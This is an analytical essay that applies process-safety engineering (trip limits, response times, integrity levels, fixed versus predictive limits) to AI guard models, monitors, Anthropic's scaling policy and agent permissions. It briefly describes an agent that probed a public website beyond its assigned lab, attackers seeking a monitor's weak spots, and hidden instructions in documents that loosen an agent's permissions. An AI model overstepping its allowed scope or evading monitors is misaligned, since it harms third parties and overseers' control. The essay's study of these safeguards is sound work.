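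The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces the paper *AI Guardrails*, suggests that the idea of a guardrail may be too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks. A safety engineer would ask whether a guard model shares the failures of the model it guards. In the extreme case, two identical copies of a program given the same input make the same mistake. A guard model has a different task and may see different instructions, but if both models learned from similar data, a harmful request in an obscure language or a made-up code may get past both.

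Suppose attackers get a harmful answer out of a model on 1 attempt in 100, and the guard misses 5 per cent of harmful answers in general testing. If the failures are independent, 1 attempt in 2,000 succeeds. But the prompts that beat the model may also be the ones that confuse the guard. If the guard misses 60 per cent of the harmful answers those prompts produce, about 1 attempt in 170 succeeds. Developers can measure the difference by testing the guard on cases that have already got past the model. A miss rate from any other sample is little help in estimating how often both layers fail together.

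Ordinary software can supply a more diverse layer. A fixed cap on how many records an agent may download works regardless of what the agent or the user writes. Such caps are crude, like the relief valve, and they limit only the actions that someone thought to cap.

The formula for the alarm gap also applies to human supervision of AI agents. An agent that sends one email a second sends 360 in the 6 minutes that the reactor's operator needs to respond. A supervisor who only watches for alarms can't prevent those emails, so the developer has to cap the agent's rate or make it wait for approval before it acts.

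### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Developers set limits for their most capable models in written policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In reactor terms, this was a trip, with capability as the variable and a halt as the safe state.

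Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations alone. The company gave several reasons, partly in the policy itself and partly in the announcement, Anthropic (2026):

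- If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.
- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either.
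- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which describes the highest security standard as "currently not possible".

It also considered defining the higher safeguards to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

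A process engineer would recognise this ambiguity, because the measurement error is wider than the gap between the limits and the measurement is slow. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the biological question, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. An engineer with a poor gauge lowers the trip limit and accepts more false shutdowns. Anthropic did something similar when it applied its stricter safeguards to models that it could not clearly place on either side of a threshold. Ambiguity alone is therefore a weak reason to give up a pause, and the case for doing so rests mostly on the argument about competitors. That argument does not apply to a reactor, because shutting down one plant does not make the plant next door more dangerous.

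Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make that argument for their own models, it will delay until it can too. Anthropic judges whether either condition holds. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

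The policy does have a form of change control. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic publishes each version with a log of the differences. By July it had reached version 3.4, and it can be hard to tell whether a revision has tightened or loosened a limit. In February the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team to cause a disaster far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires that the model be able to substitute for scarce world-class specialists, which is harder to meet, but the disaster need only be comparable to COVID-19, which is easier. Anthropic said it revised the threshold to track the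 threat better. A vessel's design pressure can't be changed this way, because rewording the limit doesn't change how much pressure the steel can withstand.

A plant's owner can move its trip limit too, but the consequences of moving it badly are different. Prosecutors charged five companies over Buncefield, while Anthropic's policy is voluntary. The laws the policy mentions in California, New York and the European Union mainly require developers to write and publish frameworks like Anthropic's.

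In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing AI development, though he called a pause infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, put off the early training of its next one from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for AI research. Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular risk. These events complicate the criticism, because a company without a binding pledge did slow down. Its policy had stated explicitly since version 3.1 that it was free to do so. But a trip has to work when the operator would rather carry on, and a delay the company chose for itself is no evidence that a trip would.

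Amodei also proposed legislation with speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Developers would then not control the setting, just as the separate switch at Buncefield should have put it beyond the supervisors' control. Legislators would still have to choose a variable that someone can measure in time, and Anthropic's experience with its biological thresholds suggests that this will be difficult.

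## Specifying the protective function: safe state, response time and integrity level

The builders of a trip need to know the trip limit, what the trip must do, how quickly and reliably it must act, and who may switch it off. Process engineers record these requirements in a safety requirements specification, and IEC 61511-1 lists what that specification must contain.

Suppose the trip in the pressure-limited reactor opens a valve that lets in a chemical to stop the reaction. The main entries in the trip's specification might be as follows.

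| Item | Entry for the pressure trip |
|---|---|
| Safe state | Chemical added, reaction stopped, pressure below 10 bar |
| Source of demand | Loss of cooling, about once in 10 years |
| Trip point | 8 bar |
| Response time | Sensor 1 second, logic solver 1 second, valve 8 seconds |
| Integrity | Fails at most 1 time in 50 (SIL 1), with a yearly test |
| Reset | By hand, after someone has found the cause |
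| Bypass | At most 72 hours, with smaller batches and an operator at the stop button |
| Spurious trips | At most one in 10 years |

The 2003 text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted, lists 27 items, and the 2016 edition lists 29. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) identifies the two additions as a list of the input and output devices that belong to each function, and requirements for how staff carry out the tests. The 2016 edition also words some of the older items more strictly. It appears to be the latest, since the pack of standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contained it, with a 2017 amendment. A committee is revising the parent standard, IEC 61508, which covers all industries, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

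### Defining the safe state

The 2003 text requires a defined safe state for each protective function. The 2016 edition adds that the process must be stable and that the function must have avoided or sufficiently mitigated the hazardous event. Ed Marszal, a member of the standard's committee, says the safe state is harder to define than it looks. On the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis, he advises engineers to count only the minimum set of actions sufficient to prevent the specific hazard.

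His example is a gas furnace. A shutdown closes two valves in the gas line and opens a third to vent the gas left between them. Only closing the two valves belongs to the protective function, because that is what prevents the explosion. Opening the vent makes the shutdown orderly. The distinction matters because each action included in the function adds a way for it to fail. If ten valves each fail 1 time in 100, all ten will work only about 90 per cent of the time.

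The specification must also identify states that are safe separately but dangerous together. The standard's examples are several vessels venting into one flare at once and an overloaded emergency storage tank. The invented reactor could have the same problem if a second trip stopped the stirrer whenever its motor overheated. Stopping the stirrer protects the motor and adding the chemical protects the vessel, but if both trips acted together, the chemical would not mix and the reaction would continue. Marszal notes that teams usually analyse one scenario at a time, so he wants a checklist question that makes them look for such combinations.

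A fault in the protective system also needs a planned response, which need not be a full shutdown. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal gives the example of a refinery unit that removes sulphur. Some refineries add pure oxygen to the unit's air supply so that it can process more. Too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire, so a temperature trip guards against this. If the trip's thermometer fails, shutting down the unit might force the whole refinery to stop, but continuing to add oxygen would be dangerous. The operators can instead cut off the pure oxygen and run the unit on ordinary air until someone replaces the thermometer.

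### Spurious trips, resets and bypasses

Marszal argues on the Kenexis podcast that the common engineering label "fail-safe" specifies nothing, because every valve can fail both safely and dangerously. Engineers should specify whether the equipment trips when it loses power or when it receives power. If a spring pushes a reactor's chemical valve open and air pressure holds it shut, losing air adds the chemical. This ruins a batch but protects the vessel, although the valve can still fail dangerously by sticking shut.

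Some plants choose a protective function that does not trip when power or air is lost. A hydrocracker, which breaks up heavy oil under high pressure, has a valve that vents the reactor if the reaction runs away. Venting by mistake damages equipment and sends a great deal of flammable gas to the flare, so designers often make the valve open only when air pushes it. They must then add alarms for a broken circuit or lost air pressure, since neither would cause a trip. The specification's limit on spurious trips sets how often the plant can accept venting by mistake.

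Like HSE, the 2003 text calls for a trip to stay tripped until someone resets it, unless the specification states otherwise. Marszal prefers a separate reset for each valve or pump, so that one button doesn't put a dozen of them back into operation at once. He thinks people should normally do the resetting, but would consider an automatic reset where leaving a valve in its safe position for long would create a new hazard.

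A trip can also make its own reset impossible. If low flow stops a pump, the flow stays low because the pump has stopped, and the trip would block every attempt to restart it. According to Marszal, in another Kenexis episode, designers suspend the trip while the pump starts. The trip becomes active again if the flow reaches its proper value within a set time; otherwise, the pump stops again.

Derbyshire reports that the 2016 edition requires a bypass to have both a time limit and a substitute safeguard. For a trip without a backup, the 2003 text already required the substitute to reduce the risk at least as much as the working trip does. An operator with a stop button, who might fail 1 time in 10, could not replace a trip that fails 1 time in 50. The table therefore also specifies smaller batches, which give off less heat.

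### Response time

Marszal usually starts with a total response time of 10 seconds, with 1 second for the sensor, 1 for the logic solver and 8 for the valve. Electronics normally respond within about 0.3 seconds, but a valve moves only about an inch a second. He wants a separate figure for each component, because a valve supplier can't use a figure for the whole function.

Once the reactor's valve is open, suppose that the chemical needs another 30 seconds to spread through the vessel. The pressure therefore climbs for 40 seconds after it passes the trip point. At 1 bar a minute, it rises by a further 0.67 bar. Suppose also that the engineer has bought a better gauge for the trip, accurate to within 0.1 bar instead of 0.2. To keep the pressure below 10 bar, she needs

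highest trip point = 10 − 0.67 − 0.1 = 9.23 bar

The trip at 8 bar leaves ample margin. A trip at 9 bar would also work, but with only 14 seconds to spare. If the vessel needed a 30-inch valve that took 30 seconds to open, the whole response would take 62 seconds and the highest workable trip point would fall to 8.87 bar, so a trip at 9 bar would be too late.

The 2016 edition requires each function to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time, which it defines as the time from the initiating failure to the hazardous event if the protective function does nothing. In the reactor, the cooling fails at 6 bar. The pressure then takes 20 minutes to reach 8 bar and 2 more to reach 10, so the process safety time is 22 minutes.

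A purchaser who had only that figure might accept a valve that takes 5 minutes to open. But the trip does not act for the first 20 minutes, because the pressure is still below 8 bar. With a 5-minute valve, the pressure would pass 10 bar three minutes before the valve was fully open.

The standard's committee has therefore worked on a different quantity, the maximum equipment response time, which is measured from when the sensor reaches the trip point. Marszal explained the change on the Kenexis podcast in January 2025 with the example of a reactor whose coolant pump fails. The coolant keeps flowing for a while, the temperature then climbs through its normal range, and the heat still has to pass through the metal sleeve around the thermometer. The process safety time includes these delays, but the equipment cannot use them to respond.

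For the invented reactor, the new limit is calculated from the 2 minutes between 8 and 10 bar. Subtracting 30 seconds for the chemical to mix and 6 seconds for gauge error leaves the equipment 84 seconds to respond, and it needs 10. Marszal said that the next edition would use the new term in this requirement and keep the old one elsewhere, because so many engineers use it. A careful reader of the 2016 edition can reach the same answer, since a note to its definition requires the designer to account for process lag, but the new term makes the mistake harder to make.

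### Integrity level

A safety integrity level states how often a protective function may fail when the plant needs it. The standard sets four bands.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
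| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

To choose a level, the engineer works out how much risk remains without the trip. In the reactor, the cooling fails 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to deal with the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the vessel would burst with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

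or once in 10,000 years. Suppose that the company accepts no more than 2 bursts in a million years. The trip then has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 50, so it may fail at most 1 time in 50. This falls in the SIL 1 band.

The alarm gets credit for only a factor of 10 because it runs on the ordinary control system. Derbyshire explains that the 2016 edition caps the credit for such a system at 10 unless the company builds it to the standard. If a failure of the control system could start the accident, the engineer may count only one protection layer that depends on that system.

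The trip's failures come in two kinds. Some announce themselves, as when the valve opens for no reason. Others stay hidden until someone tests the trip or the plant needs it. If hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate λ and staff test the trip at intervals of T, a failure stays hidden for half an interval on average, so

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Suppose the sensor, logic solver and valve together have 4.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, or about one every 28 years. With a yearly test (every 8,760 hours), the average probability of failure on demand is 0.018, below the limit of 0.02.

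With a test every two years, the trip's probability of failure on demand rises to 0.036. The vessel would burst 3.6 times in a million years, nearly double the target, but the trip would still be in the SIL 1 band. A manager who knew only that the plant needed "a SIL 1 trip" could halve the test frequency without noticing that this broke the target. The specification should therefore give the required risk reduction factor of 50 as well as the band. Meeting that factor here requires a test at least every 13 months or so.

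The same calculation shows why a bypass needs a time limit. If staff switch off the trip for 72 hours a year without a substitute, it is unavailable for 0.8 per cent of the year. That raises the average probability of failure from 0.018 to about 0.026, which exceeds the limit even with yearly tests.

### What the failure probability leaves out

The calculation covers random failures, such as a broken spring or a burnt-out circuit. Plants have many similar valves, so engineers can count how often these failures happen. The calculation leaves out systematic faults, which come from mistakes in specification, design, software or maintenance and recur whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer enters the reactor's trip point as 80 bar instead of 8.0, the calculation still gives 0.018 because the hardware is as reliable as before, but the trip will fail every time.

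The yearly test may not reveal the error either. If the technician checks the valve by sending it an open command, it opens and the trip passes. To find the error, she would have to raise the pressure at the sensor to 8 bar and see whether the valve opened. The switch on Tank 912 at Buncefield had a similar fault. Staff had left its lever in a position that disabled it, which no failure rate for the switch would have included.

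According to a note to the standard's table of levels, current knowledge allows engineers to assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. The standard addresses these causes mainly by prescribing work practices, including reviews at each stage, independent assessment, control of changes and tests against the specification. These practices make mistakes less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

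According to a summary on the Kenexis site, the committee also doubted suppliers' figures for random failures, so it required a minimum amount of redundancy in addition to the calculation. The 2003 text gives a similar reason, that designs rest on many assumptions and uncertain data. Its rules for SIL 4 are stricter. A company may use a single function at that level only if it has explicitly demonstrated that the function meets its target, or if it has both extensive operating experience with the components and enough data on their failures. The company must first consider making the process inherently safer or adding other layers of protection.

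### A safe state for an AI agent

The obvious safe state for an AI agent is a halt, in which the developer withdraws the agent's access so that it can do nothing more. This is fine for an agent that only drafts letters. But if an agent rearranging a business trip halts after cancelling the old flight and before booking the new one, the traveller is stranded. The halt then meets only half of the 2016 definition, because the situation is stable but the harm has already happened.

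As with a batch reactor, the safe state depends on the stage of the work. Before the cancellation the agent should stop, but afterwards someone has to finish the booking. An engineer can specify the safe state for each stage of a reactor's operation because every batch goes through the same stages in the same order. A general agent makes up its own plan for each task, so nobody can list the stages beforehand.

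Developers can avoid part of the problem by restricting the order of the steps. If the agent must book the new flight before it cancels the old one, a halt at any moment costs at most a spare ticket. But some tasks have no good stopping point. An agent that answers emergency calls needs a replacement that can take over at once, such as the backup controller in ARIA's plans.

The sulphur unit suggests a milder response when the safeguard itself breaks down. If the program monitoring the travel agent stops working, the developer could withdraw the agent's access to payments but let it keep searching for flights. Stopping several agents at once raises the other problem in the standard's list. Suppose one agent removes a company's old firewall and a second installs the new one. Pausing either might be harmless if the other could finish the job, but pausing both after the removal would leave the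 network without a firewall.

The response-time arithmetic carries over quite directly to AI agents. Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong files at 20 a second. The monitor needs 4 seconds to read the latest actions, the system needs 1 second to withdraw the agent's access, and the file server spends another 10 seconds completing the deletions already queued. In those 15 seconds, 300 more files disappear. If the backup can restore 1,000 files, the monitor's trip point must be below 700 deletions.

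For an action that does all its harm at once, such as publishing a password, the maximum response time is zero, so no trip is fast enough. The system has to hold the action until the check is complete, which makes the check an interlock. Waiting for the check slows the agent down, so developers will want to reserve interlocks for a short list of actions.

### Why an AI monitor has no failure rate yet

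The integrity entry for an AI monitor, a model that reads what another model does and flags what looks dangerous, seems easy to fill in by testing. If the monitor catches all of 149 test attacks, standard statistics allow the tester to claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 50. That would match the reactor's trip, and a developer could probably run the test in an afternoon.

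The claim holds only if the 149 attacks are a random sample of the ones that the monitor will meet. A broken valve fails at 8 bar whatever caused the pressure to rise, so its failure rate depends mostly on the valve itself. A monitor's failure rate also depends on its inputs. It may miss almost no attacks in English and many in a language that was rare in its training data. Its failures are therefore systematic, like the mistyped trip point, and its miss rate changes when the users change, even if nobody has modified the monitor. An agent or attacker that looks for the monitor's weak spots would raise the rate further.

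The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Derbyshire describes a rule in the 2016 edition for equipment selected on past performance. The company must record the exact revision and, if the device changes, show that the old evidence still applies. AI developers often replace their models within months. Each new version of the monitor would need new evidence, and so would each new version of the agent it watches, because a different agent makes different mistakes.

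A defender of AI monitors could answer that plants already give credit to people, whose failures also depend on circumstances. The operator's 1 in 10 is a round figure that no one measured on this reactor. A developer might therefore treat a monitor like an ordinary control system and credit it with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. This seems a sensible ceiling and would prevent some extravagant claims, but it is a weaker estimate than the operator's figure. The timing of a pump failure does not depend on whether the operator is distracted, whereas a person trying to misuse a model can keep trying until the monitor misses something.

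### Are AI Safety Levels a kind of SIL?

Dalrymple and colleagues call AI Safety Levels, the scale in Anthropic's scaling policy, a type of SIL scheme. Both use a short series of numbers, with stricter requirements at higher numbers. But a SIL describes a protective function, so a SIL 3 trip is very reliable. An AI Safety Level starts from the hazard of the model itself, and a model at level 3 is more dangerous than one at level 2.

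If the reactor had a second relief valve, independent of the first and equally reliable, the vessel would burst once in a million years even without a trip. That is already better than the target, so the required level would drop from SIL 1 to none, although the vessel's contents would be just as dangerous. By contrast, adding a second filter to an AI model changes neither the model's ability to help someone make a weapon nor its level.

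AI Safety Levels are closer to the US biosafety levels, on which Anthropic loosely modelled them, than to SILs. Biosafety levels match a laboratory's containment to the organisms handled there. AI Safety Levels similarly attach safeguards to each level of capability, which is their closest resemblance to a SIL. But they mainly prescribe what the developer must do, such as restricting access or protecting the model's weights, and set no rate at which the safeguards may fail.

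To get from one scheme to the other, a developer would need the three figures that the reactor's engineer used: how often people try to get dangerous help from the model, how often each safeguard fails when they do, and how often the company will accept such an attempt succeeding. The rate of attempts could perhaps be estimated from records of blocked requests, although these leave out every attempt that nobody noticed. The failure rate of each safeguard is hard to estimate because of the problem with monitors. A company could choose its acceptable rate of success today, and publishing it would at least let outsiders judge whether a proposed set of safeguards was anywhere near strong enough.

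## Choosing a fixed, state-dependent or predictive limit

The reactor's pressure trip acts at 8 bar whatever else is happening in the vessel. An engineer could instead vary the trip point with the stage of the batch, or have a computer forecast the pressure and act only when the forecast passes 10 bar. Either change would let the plant run closer to its real limit, but the trip could then fail if the system misidentified the stage or got the forecast wrong.

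The trade-off is easiest to see in the problem of keeping a diving aircraft off the ground. Suppose a fighter dives at speed V and angle γ, and recovers by pulling up at load factor n. If its speed stays constant and the pull starts at once, the height it loses before it is level is

h = (V² / g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres a second with a load factor of 5 (a 5 g pull), the formula gives these heights.

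| Dive angle | Height lost in the recovery |
|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m |
| 30° | 210 m |
| 60° | 750 m |
| 90° | 1,420 m |

A fixed limit would be a minimum altitude, which must be 750 metres to cover 60-degree dives at this speed. The pilot may never fly lower, even in level flight. A state-dependent limit recalculates the minimum from the current speed and dive angle, so the pilot can fly low as long as the dive is shallow. A predictive limit computes the whole recovery path and compares it with the ground ahead. It would account for a mountain in front of an aircraft in level flight, which the state-dependent limit does not.

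| Limit | What it must know | Lost performance | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One measurement and one number | High in most conditions | Conditions are worse than the worst case the designer assumed |
| State-dependent | Several measurements and a rule that turns them into a threshold | Moderate | A sensor is wrong, or the rule misses a situation |
| Predictive | A model of how the system and its surroundings will develop | Low | The model omits something, so the limit acts late or without cause |

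Each step down the table permits more and adds a model that someone has to trust.

### Fixed limits and power lines

The main advantage of a fixed limit is that anyone can check it. If a pressure trip is set at 8 bar, one test at that pressure shows whether it works. If the trip point also depended on the temperature and the age of the batch, engineers would have to test many combinations of pressure, temperature and age.

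The fixed trip reduces production. Near the end of a batch, when little of the reactants is left, the pressure above 8 bar might climb at only 0.2 bar a minute. A trip at 9 bar would then leave 5 minutes before the relief valve opened, but the fixed trip stops the batch at 8 bar.

A fixed limit can also be too loose, as some power-line ratings have been. A line's rating is the most power it may carry without its conductor overheating. Current heats the conductor and the air cools it, so the same line can carry more on a cold day. In a simple model that ignores sun and wind, the conductor loses heat in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the air's, and gains heat in proportion to the square of the current. The rating then varies as

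rating ∝ √(highest conductor temperature − air temperature)

Suppose a power line's conductor can safely reach 100 °C, and its owner has rated the line at 1,000 megawatts, assuming air at 40 °C. The line could safely carry about 1,225 megawatts at 10 °C but only about 957 at 45 °C. The fixed rating would therefore allow too much power on the hottest days, when people are running their air conditioners.

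According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), ratings that understate a line's capacity restrict flows unnecessarily and can raise costs, while ratings that overstate it may cause reliability and safety problems. The commission gave both errors as reasons for its Order 881, which requires ratings that apply for no more than an hour, use an up-to-date forecast of air temperature and assume no solar heating at night. Operators must use these ratings for transmission service ending within 10 days, and seasonal ratings for service ending later.

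Dynamic ratings also account for conditions such as wind and cloud, or the tension and sag of the line itself. They can be more accurate, but FERC chose not to require them because it found that the evidence before it did not support a mandate. The order lets an operator use a temporary alternative rating when safety or reliability requires it.

The extra model has taken longer to install than FERC planned. The original deadline was July 2025. By June of that year, FERC had extended it for the large regional grid operators, to dates ranging from April 2026 for PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, to the end of 2028 for New York and for MISO in the Midwest. MISO's independent market monitor estimated that the lack of temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings had cost customers an extra half a billion dollars between 2023 and 2024.

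PJM's preparations show one way to keep such a limit checkable. According to *FERC-881* (Le, 2026), PJM told line owners to submit lookup tables by 10 December 2025 and to keep using the old tables in the meantime. An engineer can review a table of ratings line by line before anyone relies on it, which is much harder with a program that calculates each rating as it runs.

### Airbus and Boeing

In normal law, the mode an Airbus airliner uses when its flight computers are working fully, the pilot commands a load factor with the sidestick and the computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces. Airbus (2023) lists protections for angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank, load factor and low energy. The low-energy protection can add engine thrust.

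Some of these limits change with the aircraft's state. *A320 Protections* (AF330, 2015), a forum post that appears to copy the aircraft's manual, gives a load factor range of −1 to 2.5 g with the flaps in and 0 to 2 g with them out. The nose-up limit is 30 degrees for most flap settings and falls to 25 at low speed. The angle-of-attack protection works in stages. The stick starts to command angle of attack directly above a first threshold, and the engines go to full go-around thrust above a higher one, according to *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, from the manual of the flight-simulator project FlyByWire.

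The pilot can fly freely within these limits but cannot use the stick to exceed them. On the Boeing 777, by contrast, the controls get heavier and warnings sound as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. The pilot can also turn off the main flight computers with a guarded overhead switch.

The case for Boeing's soft limits is that designers can't foresee everything. Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot, set it out for the US pilots' union in a report, Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*. He argued that designing out pilot error may just replace it with design error, and gave several examples:

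- An A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993 on a wet runway and skimmed over the water. Its computers allowed reverse thrust only with weight on both main wheels, and there was too little weight on them. The braking systems came on late and the aircraft ran out of runway.
- The designers of the F-16's flight computers had not predicted one kind of deep stall. The limits then denied pilots the control movements they needed to get out of it, and the only option left was to eject. The designers later added a manual override.
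- Lightning had welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place, which gave false stall warnings. A hard limit acting on that reading could stop a pilot from flying slowly enough to land.

In each example, the measurement or the rule stopped matching reality, as expected from the table. A fixed limit that might have avoided the Warsaw problem would have been useless, because reverse thrust has to be available on the ground and unavailable in the air.

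Rogers also argued that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be free to overload the wings. He wrote in his report that a load above 3.8 g may damage the aircraft, but hitting the ground damages it more (quoted in Aviation Today, 1999).

His committee tested that situation by having its pilots fly simulated terrain escapes in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. In the Airbus, the pilot applies full thrust and pulls the stick all the way back, and the computers hold the best angle of attack or the highest permitted load. In the 777, the pilot pitches up to 20 degrees and then has to keep the nose just below the point where the stall warning starts. The committee found no distinct advantage for the 777's soft limits, and the pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus.

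This is probably because a pilot with a hard limit can pull up without hesitating. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, investigators found that the aircraft, an older Boeing with conventional controls, could have been 300 feet above the point where it hit if the pilots had held the pull-up perfectly.

The committee still preferred soft limits, and called this a subjective judgement. The tests could not show whether soft or hard limits were better overall, because they covered an emergency that the designers had planned for, with every sensor working. Rogers suggested hard limits with a quick cut-out switch as a compromise.

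Hard limits also allow a lighter aircraft. Designers leave a margin between the highest operating speed and the higher speed the structure must withstand. According to Airbus' *Tuning of High Speed Protections* (2023), hard high-speed protection permits a smaller margin, which lowers the design loads and saves significant weight. The structure's safety then depends partly on the protection working.

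Airbus says that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and those aircraft also improved in other ways. Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among the protected aircraft, so the figure is little help in deciding whether limits should be hard or soft. The Airbus protections survive any single system failure, but several failures can disable some or all of them.

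### The F-16's automatic recovery

Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots lose consciousness in tight turns or lose track of which way is up. Amy Burns, who managed the US Air Force's work on the problem, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had added six warning systems to the aircraft without changing the accident rate. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots switched the systems off or ignored warnings that came too early.

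The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, flies the recovery itself. It works in four steps.

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map.
2. The computer scans the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a single profile.
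3. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot started a recovery now. The path consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, adds that the model includes the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
4. At the instant the predicted path touches the profile, according to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot flies the recovery. It then hands control back.

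The system therefore needs to predict only its own manoeuvre, not what the pilot intends. That manoeuvre is always the same, and engineers can test it. The Air Force's tests included more than 1,600 automatic recoveries.

How late the system should act was a separate research problem. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold and then rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The nuisance budget is the time between the moment when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when it would still clear the ground.

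According to Burns, pilots did not want to have less than about 1.5 seconds of reaction time left. Her team set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remained, which is too little time for most pilots to save themselves but enough for a computer. The designers measured the margin in time because the same height gives different amounts of time in different dives. In 0.8 seconds, the aircraft loses about 170 metres of height in the 60-degree dive above and about 35 metres in the 10-degree dive.

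The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their aims: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and then prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and it then gives no protection. Doing no harm also means acting only when there is reasonable certainty that acting won't make things worse. A reactor trip can add its chemical when it loses power, which ruins a batch, but an aircraft that pulled 5 g whenever its data looked doubtful might kill its pilot. Auto GCAS therefore has to not act when its data are doubtful.

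Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, covering 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The company developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, so its count is not independent, but an aircraft pulling itself out of a dive while its pilot is unconscious is fairly strong evidence of a save. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the accidents in the historical record, but that figure is a goal, not a rate measured in service.

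The predictive limit also has more parts that can fail, because it needs the map, the navigation data and the computer that combines them. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site, that Auto GCAS can't act if the mission computer that feeds it has failed. The Air Force's F-22 programme kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude, so it went back to a fixed limit. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots may trust the system too much and fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them.

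### Limits on an AI agent

A fixed limit on an AI agent might allow 50 emails an hour, or network connections only to listed addresses. In a home experiment, Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, asked an agent to map the weak points of a practice website he had set up in an isolated lab. The agent instead probed a version of the same site on the public internet. Restricting the agent to the lab's range of addresses solved the problem.

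The restriction worked because Buchanan knew in advance every address the task required. A fixed cap relies on the guess that harm rises with the quantity it counts, which is a poor guess for an open-ended task. One email can leak a trade secret, while a newsletter to 10,000 subscribers may be harmless. A cap low enough to prevent much harm would also stop much of the useful work, as the 750-metre floor does in level flight.

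Permissions that depend on context are the counterpart of temperature-adjusted ratings. For example, a customer service agent could be allowed to read a customer's record only while that customer has an open complaint. The rule depends on which task is under way and who asked for it, and the agent often has to infer this from text that other people wrote. People can manipulate this context to loosen the limit, which they can't do with air temperature. A fraudster can open a complaint in a customer's name to unlock the record, or hide instructions in a document that the agent reads. In open-ended work, nobody can list all the contexts beforehand, so a rule will sometimes work as written in a situation its author had not imagined, as happened in the landing at Warsaw.

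Boeing's soft limits are a poor model for AI agents. A soft limit makes sense when the pilot is the most trustworthy judge on board. If people don't trust the agent, letting it exceed a limit whenever it thinks the case is exceptional defeats the limit's purpose. A hard limit on the agent that only a person can override keeps most of what Rogers wanted.

A forecasting monitor would estimate the consequences of each action and block only the harmful ones. This is feasible now for some software, because a developer can run a command on a copy of the system and look at the result. But an agent's emails can't be tested this way, because there is no copy of the people who read them. The F-16's computer has to predict one manoeuvre a few seconds ahead using well-known physics, whereas the effects of cancelling a supplier's contract unfold over months and depend on what the supplier decides to do.

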